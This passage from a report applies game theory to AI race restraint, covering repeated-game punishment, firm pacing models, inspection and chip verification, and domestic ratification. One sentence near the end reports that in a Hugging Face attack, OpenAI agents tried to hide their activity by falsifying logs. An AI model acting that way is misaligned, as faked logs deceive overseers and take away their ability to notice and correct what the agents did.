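The simplest such arrangement is the grim trigger. Each player holds back until the other races, and then races for ever.

If both follow it, each gets C in every round. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

C + δC + δ<sup>2</sup>C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A player that breaks the agreement gets T once and then R in every later round, which is worth

T + δR/(1 − δ).

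Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the running example, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. If δ is 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4, so both sides race.

The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be another round. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, the 20% stopping chance has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8.

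The larger the gain from racing alone, the more patient both sides have to be. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.96.

The threat to race forever is partly believable because once both sides are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. But both would be better off forgiving the breach and returning to the agreement. If A expects B to forgive a breach, A has less to fear from cheating.

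### Many agreements could enforce themselves

The grim trigger can support many arrangements besides mutual restraint, including unequal ones. Suppose both sides hold back in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth A races while B holds back. A averages 3.5 per round and B averages 2.25. This may seem unfair to B, but if B is patient enough it will keep to the arrangement, because a permanent race would give it only 1 per round.

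This is an example of the folk theorem, which got its name because many game theorists knew the result before anyone claimed it. According to the theorem, players who are patient enough and likely enough to meet again can sustain any outcome they could have agreed on under enforceable contracts, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the running example, each side can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by racing.

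The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), points out that having so many equilibria greatly limits what game theory can predict. It adds that if every player cautiously defects until the other side cooperates, nobody ever cooperates. Players need some way to settle on one equilibrium, such as a focal point or the fairness norms discussed earlier.

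The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which starts by holding back and then copies the other side's last move. It won a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who proposed it as a general model of human cooperation. Binmore thinks this claim is too strong. When Axelrod simulated evolution among 63 strategies, six survived, and tit-for-tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the final mixture. The grim trigger does very well in simulations that start with a different mix of strategies. There is also an equilibrium in which both players race in the first round and switch to restraint in the second.

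Tit-for-tat punishes less severely than the grim trigger, so it needs more patient players. In the running example, a player that races once and then accepts its punishment gets 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least two-thirds. Its advantage is that a side that cheats can return to cooperation. However, if one side races by mistake and both follow tit-for-tat strictly afterwards, they will take turns racing.

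With more than two players, the victim doesn't have to do the punishing. If one of five companies broke an agreement, the other four could stop sharing security research with it, and could also exclude any company that continued to share. Binmore uses such chains of punishment to explain how societies maintain authority without an outside enforcer. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, a critique of his theory, objects that folk-theorem equilibria lack dynamic stability when there are several players, meaning that the players might not return to the equilibrium after a disturbance. This is a serious worry for an industry whose members change every few years.

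The basic theorem also assumes that everyone notices a breach, which is far from certain in AI development and is the subject of the next section.

### When a round of racing could end the game

Punishment works only if the cheat is still vulnerable to it. Suppose a side that races alone has a chance h of gaining a decisive lead before its rival responds, and then gets T in every later round because nobody can punish it. If it fails, both sides race for ever and get R. The condition for restraint becomes

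δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The chance of a decisive lead thus has the same effect as impatience. If δ is 0.9 and permanent victory is worth 5 per round, the same as racing alone, restraint in the running example fails once h passes about 0.44. If victory is worth 10 per round, restraint fails once h passes about 0.20.

The RAND model discussed earlier gives a similar result, although countries receive the prize only at the end. With payoffs of T = 7, C = 6 and R = 5, and ignoring what countries earn along the way, a country that accelerates for one round expects 7 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, its rival accelerates too and the expected payoff falls to 5. Restraint is worth 6, so it holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is no more than 50%. If the rival could never respond, accelerating would be worth 7 and restraint would fail however distant AGI was.

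A known last round is a more serious problem. Suppose both sides know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start. Binmore compares this with politicians who lose influence near the end of their time in office.

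This argument depends on each side being certain that the other reasons the same way. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that always defecting is not the best response to every strategy, even when the number of rounds is known. Suppose A thinks that B either follows the grim trigger or always races. If B follows the grim trigger, A gets 32 over ten rounds by holding back until the last one, and 14 by always racing. If B always races, A loses only 1 by holding back in the first round and racing afterwards. Ignoring discounting, A should start by holding back if it puts the chance that B follows the grim trigger above about 5%.

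For AI, the last round could be the development of a system that gives its owner a decisive lead. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen, which helps to sustain restraint. But if both sides can see that h is rising and know when it will pass the critical level, that moment acts as a known last round, and restraint can unravel long before it. An agreement that holds capabilities at a level where h is low avoids this problem, while one that slows progress only delays the critical round.

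### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when profit-seeking companies would slow down without any government requiring it. It appeared on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier.

In the model, each of two firms can develop at any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk is either constant or rises with the firm's distance above the threshold. Stopping development doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models remain above the threshold until it catches up.

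Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the "racing profile", both firms always develop at full speed. In the "pacing profile", a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either its rival or safety catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed g. The leader gives up its lead because its rival then also has a reason to slow down.

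Which pattern is stable depends on the risk of racing. Fudenberg and Koh measure this as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual risk. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
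- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. Between the two cutoffs, the situation resembles an assurance game, because each firm would like both to slow down but won't slow down itself if it expects the other to race forever.

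The paper's examples mostly use α = 2 and β = 1. With g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing about 0.34, but racing is still an equilibrium.

The table shows how much risk these firms would accept if the paper's time unit is a year and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The last column gives the longest time firms could keep new capabilities secret without making pacing unstable.

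| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster within a year | Stable patterns without secrecy | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | Racing and pacing | About 1 month |
| 0.9 | 59% | Racing and pacing | About 7 months |
| 1.2 | 70% | Pacing | Any length |

Firms with these payoffs would race even if they faced a one-in-three chance of disaster each year. Each earns more when both race than when both pace, so at that level of risk they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Where firms prefer mutual pacing, they can sustain it without outside enforcement as long as they see each other's progress immediately. If one speeds up, the other responds right away, so the first never gets a full round of the temptation payoff, T.

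Secrecy restores the incentive to race. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it, so a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With any such delay, mutual racing is an equilibrium even when the hazard is high. They therefore argue that firms could benefit from evaluators who report on internal models.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Greater patience helps when the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, because patient firms care more about the danger later in the race.

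The starting point matters too. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, two equal firms will race, because a long pause would sacrifice growth while the existing danger continued. In the 0.9 row of the table, they would wait at most about six weeks for safety to catch up. This limit is short partly because the paper uses a discount rate of 3, at which a dollar of profit a year from now is worth about 5 cents today. With a rate of 1.2, they would wait up to about four and a half months, and pacing would survive nearly two years of secrecy. These figures are not forecasts for real companies.

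The model leaves out several things that could change its results. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and any concern for the public would make pacing easier. They cannot speed up safety by spending more on it. Both know exactly where the threshold is, which no real company does. The model also has no third firm that could overtake them, and no point at which one of them wins permanently. If one firm could gain a decisive lead, the end-of-game problem would return.

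Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a prize that favours whichever lab arrives first. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. They keep to that choice while AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing the best human scientists. Left to themselves, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The racing speed and its 75% risk are assumptions from a scenario, so the comparison between racing and the common rule matters more than the numbers.

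If one of Gan's labs adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, as expected when labs choose once and cannot punish each other. Real companies are probably somewhere between the two models, because they can respond to each other but not immediately. Gan also finds that the White House accord would not slow the labs, since it doesn't limit the computing power they can devote to capability research.

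### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary GovAI draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a different bargain between two states. The leader shares some of its AI technology, and in return the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they aren't building weapons.

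In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery could be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research, and it shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, cooperation ends for good.

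In the model, a larger gap often makes agreement easier, because a laggard with little chance of winning has less reason to race. But when ordinary AI progress is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the leader may stop sharing once the laggard is no longer a threat. A deal may then require an intermediate gap. In one example, both states cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share.

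Lowering the stakes sometimes prevents an agreement. In the same example, cutting the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per round makes an agreement impossible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard is willing to give up, but a race is no longer bad enough for the leader to want to avoid it.

The leader could offer money instead of technology, but the payments might not last. The gap would grow as the leader kept making discoveries, and eventually the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard would expect this and start racing earlier, while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying even sooner, so the deal could unravel before it began. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume racing.

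Some versions of the agreement hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. They hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe, because secret research is then not worthwhile for the laggard.

Stafford and Trager compare their agreement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and won promises of help with civilian nuclear energy. Some of those countries had bargaining power because they were close to building a bomb. The comparison is disputed, since one historian denies that the United States had committed itself to such help when it signed the treaty. Some studies also suggest that countries receiving civilian nuclear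 help were more likely to seek weapons.

The model has a more basic problem when applied to superintelligence. It assumes that the laggard agrees to let the leader win and that losing harms the laggard by a fixed amount in each round. A government that expected the winner to dominate it would consider losing much worse, and it would lose its power to punish the leader just when it most needed that power. The agreement seems better suited to a technology that would leave the loser poorer but still secure.

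## How good monitoring has to be

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if someone notices the cheating in time to respond. No inspection system would catch every breach of an AI agreement, but an imperfect one can still deter cheating, because a government deciding whether to cheat weighs what it could gain against the chance of getting caught.

### The detection threshold

Suppose B considers racing in secret while A holds back. With probability m, A finds out in time and races too, so B gets R. Otherwise B gets T. If B holds back, it gets C. Restraint is therefore at least as good for B when (1 − m)T + mR ≤ C, or

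m ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the running example, the required chance of detection is 2/4, or 0.5. Inspectors who miss half of all violations could still deter them. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 5, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough.

A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. If B also forfeits a deposit worth 4 when A catches it, its payoff in that case falls from 1 to −3, and m needs to be only 0.25. Combining several weak detection methods can also help. Three independent methods that each have a 25% chance of exposing a violation have a 58% chance together, though the combined chance is lower if the same trick can defeat more than one of them.

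All this applies to a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, monitoring matters only because it raises each side's confidence towards q\*.

### How late a finding can come

In repeated play, a cheat that goes unnoticed for k rounds gets T in each of them and R in every later round. Restraint holds when

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With k = 1, this is the grim-trigger condition. If δ is 0.9, then δ<sup>6</sup> is about 0.53 and δ<sup>7</sup> is about 0.48, so A can take at most six rounds to notice. If each round of secret racing also has a 10% chance of producing a permanent lead worth T per round, A can take at most three rounds.

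Inspectors may instead have the same chance of finding the project in every round. At δ = 0.9, an 11% chance per round is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors would then take nine rounds on average to find the project, but the risk of early discovery affects the cheat's decision more than the chance of late discovery.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a government that has done nothing wrong. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes false alarms, which occur with probability α when the inspected side is obeying the rules, from missed violations, which occur with probability β when it isn't. The detection probability m is 1 − β.

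If A races after every alarm, honest restraint is worth less to B, and the threshold rises to

m ≥ ((T − C) + α(C − R))/(T − R).

If α is 10%, m has to be 0.55 rather than 0.5. The bigger problem is that the agreement would last only ten rounds on average, even if both sides always kept it.

Most alarms may be false if cheating is rare. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating, and A's inspectors catch 80% of violations and raise false alarms 10% of the time. After an alarm, the probability that B is cheating is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If A waits for a second, independent check with the same error rates, two alarms raise this probability to 77%. Requiring both alarms reduces the detection rate to 64%, which is still above the threshold, and the false alarm rate to 1%. An agreement therefore benefits from a step between suspicion and retaliation, such as a challenge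 inspection, provided it doesn't take too long.

### Why both sides randomise

Inspections cost money, so A would rather not inspect B if B is complying. But if A never inspects, B will cheat. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn began the study of such inspection games in the early 1960s, prompted by the problem of monitoring American and Soviet arms agreements, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015).

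Suppose an inspection costs A 0.1 and always exposes cheating. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | 2.9, 3 | 0.9, 1 |
| **A does not inspect** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

No cell is stable. If B complies, A stops inspecting; then B cheats, A inspects again, and B goes back to complying. In the only equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two options. A inspects half the time, and B cheats 10% of the time.

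B's rate of cheating depends on A's payoffs, not on B's own. If a harsher penalty cuts B's payoff when caught to −3, A inspects only a quarter of the time and B still cheats 10% of the time. Lowering the cost of an inspection to 0.02 reduces B's cheating to 2% of the time. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes the same pattern between an employer and a worker, where the worker's chance of shirking equals the cost of an inspection divided by the wage.

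A does better if it can commit to a rate of inspection. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, B always complies, and A's average payoff rises from 2.7 to about 2.95. The timing still has to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a version in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the other side can count them. An inspector that commits to its random strategy gets compliance only while it has visits left, so a treaty that allowed, say, three inspections a year would be weakest after the third.

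### An agreement with a clock

These calculations treat the time available for a response as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) shows how that time could shrink during a pause that both sides are keeping. The paper offers a test for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040.

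The model has a leader government and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress but slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

During a mutual pause, both governments continue safety research and stop making AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. But their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more to use. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart.

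Gan's game covers one "review block", the decisions both governments make at one public review date:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month if one side is cheating.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
3. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses either to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If inspectors expose a lone cheat within the response window, the other government can restart its own development. If they don't, the cheat gets T.

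In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each government and strategic control is worth 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

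This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation requires at least a 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, chance of detecting cheating. If the response window is 12 months, inspectors reach that threshold at a rate of 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. A shorter window requires a higher rate. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 times the rate, and each gains only 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056 findings per month.

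| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so cooperation can last only until the window falls to 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than cooperate under the monitoring required. Even before month 18.9, mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

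| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation cannot start |

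Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more rewarding. Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two governments would pay for that much only if monitoring became cheaper.

Gan advises writing verified safety research into the agreement, making monitoring cheaper and responses faster, and either tightening the detection deadline over time or scheduling an earlier restart. A rule requiring inspectors to find cheating within a year would suit the start of the pause, but a project launched in month 12 could overtake the leader in less than a year. Better security would also help, since halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. In this model, the catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because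 computing power grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from shrinking.

Restraint by the leader alone can backfire. Capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from its own AI from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous.

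The dates are only illustrative, since Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control. If those values are wrong, deterrence gives little protection, because a government that cheated anyway at the threshold would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate either government would pay for. The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

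A threat to join a race can also lack credibility because the race is too dangerous. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the underlying scenario, a leader that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, as in the game of chicken. Safety research during the pause makes a race easier to survive, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4.

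### Building the rules into the chips

Monitoring might become cheaper and faster if AI chips did some of it. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a secure processor to each chip. The processor would report what the chip had been doing under a verification-based agreement, and would also block forbidden uses under a ruleset-based one.

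The payoffs are on the same scale as in the earlier bargaining example from this study, with cooperation worth 1 and losing or catastrophe worth 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe in a race, and P the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

W(1 − d)P < 1.

If W is 1.5 and d is 0.1, P has to be below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect verification to keep P fairly close to 0.5, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach. Rulesets make cheating harder, but may give a side that cheats successfully a bigger head start, since the rules would still restrict its rival's chips. A software flaw that unlocked many chips at once would be especially dangerous.

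So verification gives a defector the smaller head start, but it leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of it to forbidden work immediately, and the resulting race could be very fast. Fear of such a race may discourage defection, but it doesn't help if the agreement fails because of a false alarm.

Either type depends on catching tampered chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one in 1,000 chips. If 1,000 chips were compromised, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, which is above the threshold in the running example. But it would be nearly useless against someone who needed to compromise only one chip, for example to steal a powerful model.

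### When inspection exposes too much

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that governments would accept enough monitoring. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. A rival could learn a great deal about military weaknesses and industrial secrets from this access.

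Nuclear inspections avoided this problem because inspectors at a power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States could therefore open their plants at an acceptable risk to their security.

In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than a mutual race. If inspections good enough to reach the 50% threshold would expose secrets worth more than 2, both sides would refuse them. Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not this loss, so it may make agreements look easier to reach than they are.

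Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones. The cartel could require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, use special chips, run on isolated networks or explain their decisions in ways that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy its military AI. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The superpowers deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

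They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products. Companies also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside the treaty could have cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. And governments can provide enforcement that companies could not afford themselves.

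The cartel would do little to support a pause, because it would regulate how armies use AI rather than how capable AI becomes. A government that wanted a secret weapon could also leave off the watermark, so inspectors would still have to find unmarked systems. Vaynman and Volpe set aside the fear of a decisive strategic advantage by assuming that secret advantages would be short-lived and limited, and that the first state to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals.

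### Checking computers without reading the code

Verification researchers reply that inspectors can check compliance with many rules without seeing a model's code or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and reports from personnel. Inspectors could tap network connections, measure activity with sensors and rerun parts of a declared task to see whether the results match.

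Each side may worry that the other has hidden a back door in the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. The method records evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of on every chip. Inspectors would need further checks to work out whether the recorded activity broke any rules.

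These methods answer the objection best for limits on large training runs, where inspectors mainly need to know how much computing took place and for what declared purpose. They help much less with a rule like the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions, because compliance depends on how armed forces use their systems.

They also work only at sites inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and divide monitoring into controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible. Inspectors could shut down a known site if other checks failed, and governments could track new production because so few companies make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

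Monitoring is weakest at detecting hidden sites. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large, distinctive cooling equipment. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner actively hides it.

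That is a serious problem for strict compute caps. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations per run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about a month. Inspectors would probably have to rely on whistleblowers, spies and sales records to find the site. Existing records identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million.

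They do not model what happens after inspectors find a violation, so their results don't show whether detection would come in time. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the field as nascent and warn that some of the necessary research cannot be rushed, so governments that want better methods would have to start work well before they sign an agreement.

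## Two-level games: negotiating abroad and at home

Inspectors may discover that a government has broken an agreement without learning why. Its leader may have meant to keep the promise but failed because the legislature, the courts or the companies refused to go along. So far we have mostly treated each government as a single player with one set of payoffs. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) dropped this assumption to explain an agreement that would be puzzling if each government were a single player.

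### The Bonn summit

In the mid-1970s, the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful governments shouldn't have to rescue spendthrift ones, and the Germans complained about how much oil Americans imported. At the Bonn summit in 1978, all three made concessions. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised to aim for 7% growth in Japan, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. They kept almost all of these promises, although American oil prices didn't reach world levels until October 1981.

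Putnam found that each government contained a powerful minority that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding, so the deal was not a simple exchange of concessions. Officials around Schmidt favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the Finance Ministry, the central bank and a party in his coalition. Schmidt acted reluctant and let himself be pushed. In Tokyo, the trade ministry used American pressure against the Ministry of Finance. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign officials to press them harder on oil. In Putnam's judgement, neither the minorities nor the foreign pressure would have succeeded alone.

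A restraint agreement could come about in the same way. Officials in Washington who want limits on AI but have failed to get domestic support might get it if China offered something valuable in return, and the same could happen in Beijing.

### Win-sets

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, including a formal vote, that is needed to approve a deal or carry it out. For example, ratification fails if a country's trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme its government negotiated.

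Constituents can only approve or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the talks abroad. A side's win-set is the set of international deals that would win the necessary approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating a limit on AI development, whose strictness runs from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). A can ratify anything from 3 to 6, and B anything from 5 to 10. Within the overlap, A wants the loosest limit and B wants the strictest. If they agree on the midpoint of the overlap, the results are as follows.

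| A can ratify | B can ratify | Possible deals | Middle of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 to 5.4 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 | 5.6 to 10 | 5.6 to 6 | 5.8 |
| 3 to 5.4 | 5.6 to 10 | None | None |
| 3 to 4.5 | 5 to 10 | None | None |

A gets a looser limit if its win-set is slightly smaller, but there is no deal if the win-set shrinks to the range 3–4.5. In the fourth row, two modest constraints together rule out every deal, as the two opposing commitments did in the earlier example.

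The size of a win-set depends partly on what constituents expect to happen without an agreement. A senator who thinks AI is safe, and whose state earns money from data centres, loses little if the talks fail and can be selective about which agreements to support. For the same reason, Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets and to make fewer but better agreements. Both the United States and China are fairly self-sufficient.

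Divisions at home can make a deal easier. Suppose negotiators could propose either a cap on training or compulsory inspections. In this adaptation of Putnam's example, 45% of legislators would accept only the cap, 45% would accept only inspections, and 10% would accept either. Each proposal would pass with 55% support. If instead 90% would accept only the cap and 10% would accept either, inspections would fail. The negotiator therefore has fewer options when the legislature is more united.

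This result depends on the voting rule. If ratification requires a two-thirds majority, both proposals fail in the divided legislature, but the united legislature still passes the cap. Domestic division may therefore help an American president who needs only a simple majority and hurt one who needs a two-thirds vote for a treaty.

Negotiators' tactics matter too. Each negotiator wants the other side's win-set to be large but has mixed feelings about their own, because a large win-set makes a deal easier to reach but weakens their bargaining position. A president who prepares the public for compromise will find it harder to appear unyielding abroad. Stirring up public opposition to a rival also carries a risk, because the president may not be able to reduce it later.

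### Promises a leader cannot deliver

Most of the failures discussed so far involve voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal because it gains by doing so. Involuntary defection occurs when a government breaks a deal because it cannot get it ratified. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress refused to approve the change.

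Cheating by a leader and a lack of votes at home need different remedies. A deposit held abroad can stop a leader from cheating, but it cannot win the missing votes unless the people who vote would bear the loss. A policy of racing forever after any breach may punish a government that had no way to comply.

At Bonn, the negotiators seem to have worried more about involuntary defection than about cheating. Their agreement had no safeguards against it when it was deliberate, and Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. But the Americans worked hard to persuade the others that Carter could deliver what he offered and no more. Before the summit, he sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn to help argue that freeing oil prices was politically possible by 1981 but not immediately.

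The order in which the two sides act can limit the damage from a failed ratification. Suppose B starts holding back as soon as it signs, and A will race if ratification fails. In the running example, B gets 3 if A ratifies and 0 if A doesn't, compared with 1 from a mutual race. B should therefore sign only if it thinks A has a better than one-in-three chance of ratifying. If B instead waits for A to ratify before holding back, it still gets 1 when ratification fails, so any chance of ratification makes signing worthwhile.

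Doubt about ratification can also hurt A. If B thinks A may fail to ratify, the agreement is worth less to B, so B can ask for more in return. Putnam notes that this gives B a reason to pretend to have doubts.

The US–China channel for AI incidents shows that even a small promise may need approval and action at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Without such rules, Washington could break its promise to warn Beijing because no company had reported the incident. Even the company may not know in time. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the OpenAI agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

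### Do tied hands win concessions?

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede, and one of his examples was an American executive branch whose position Congress had fixed by law. Political scientists call this idea the Schelling conjecture, and the second row of the table shows a simple case. American negotiators used it in the 1970s talks over the Panama Canal, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

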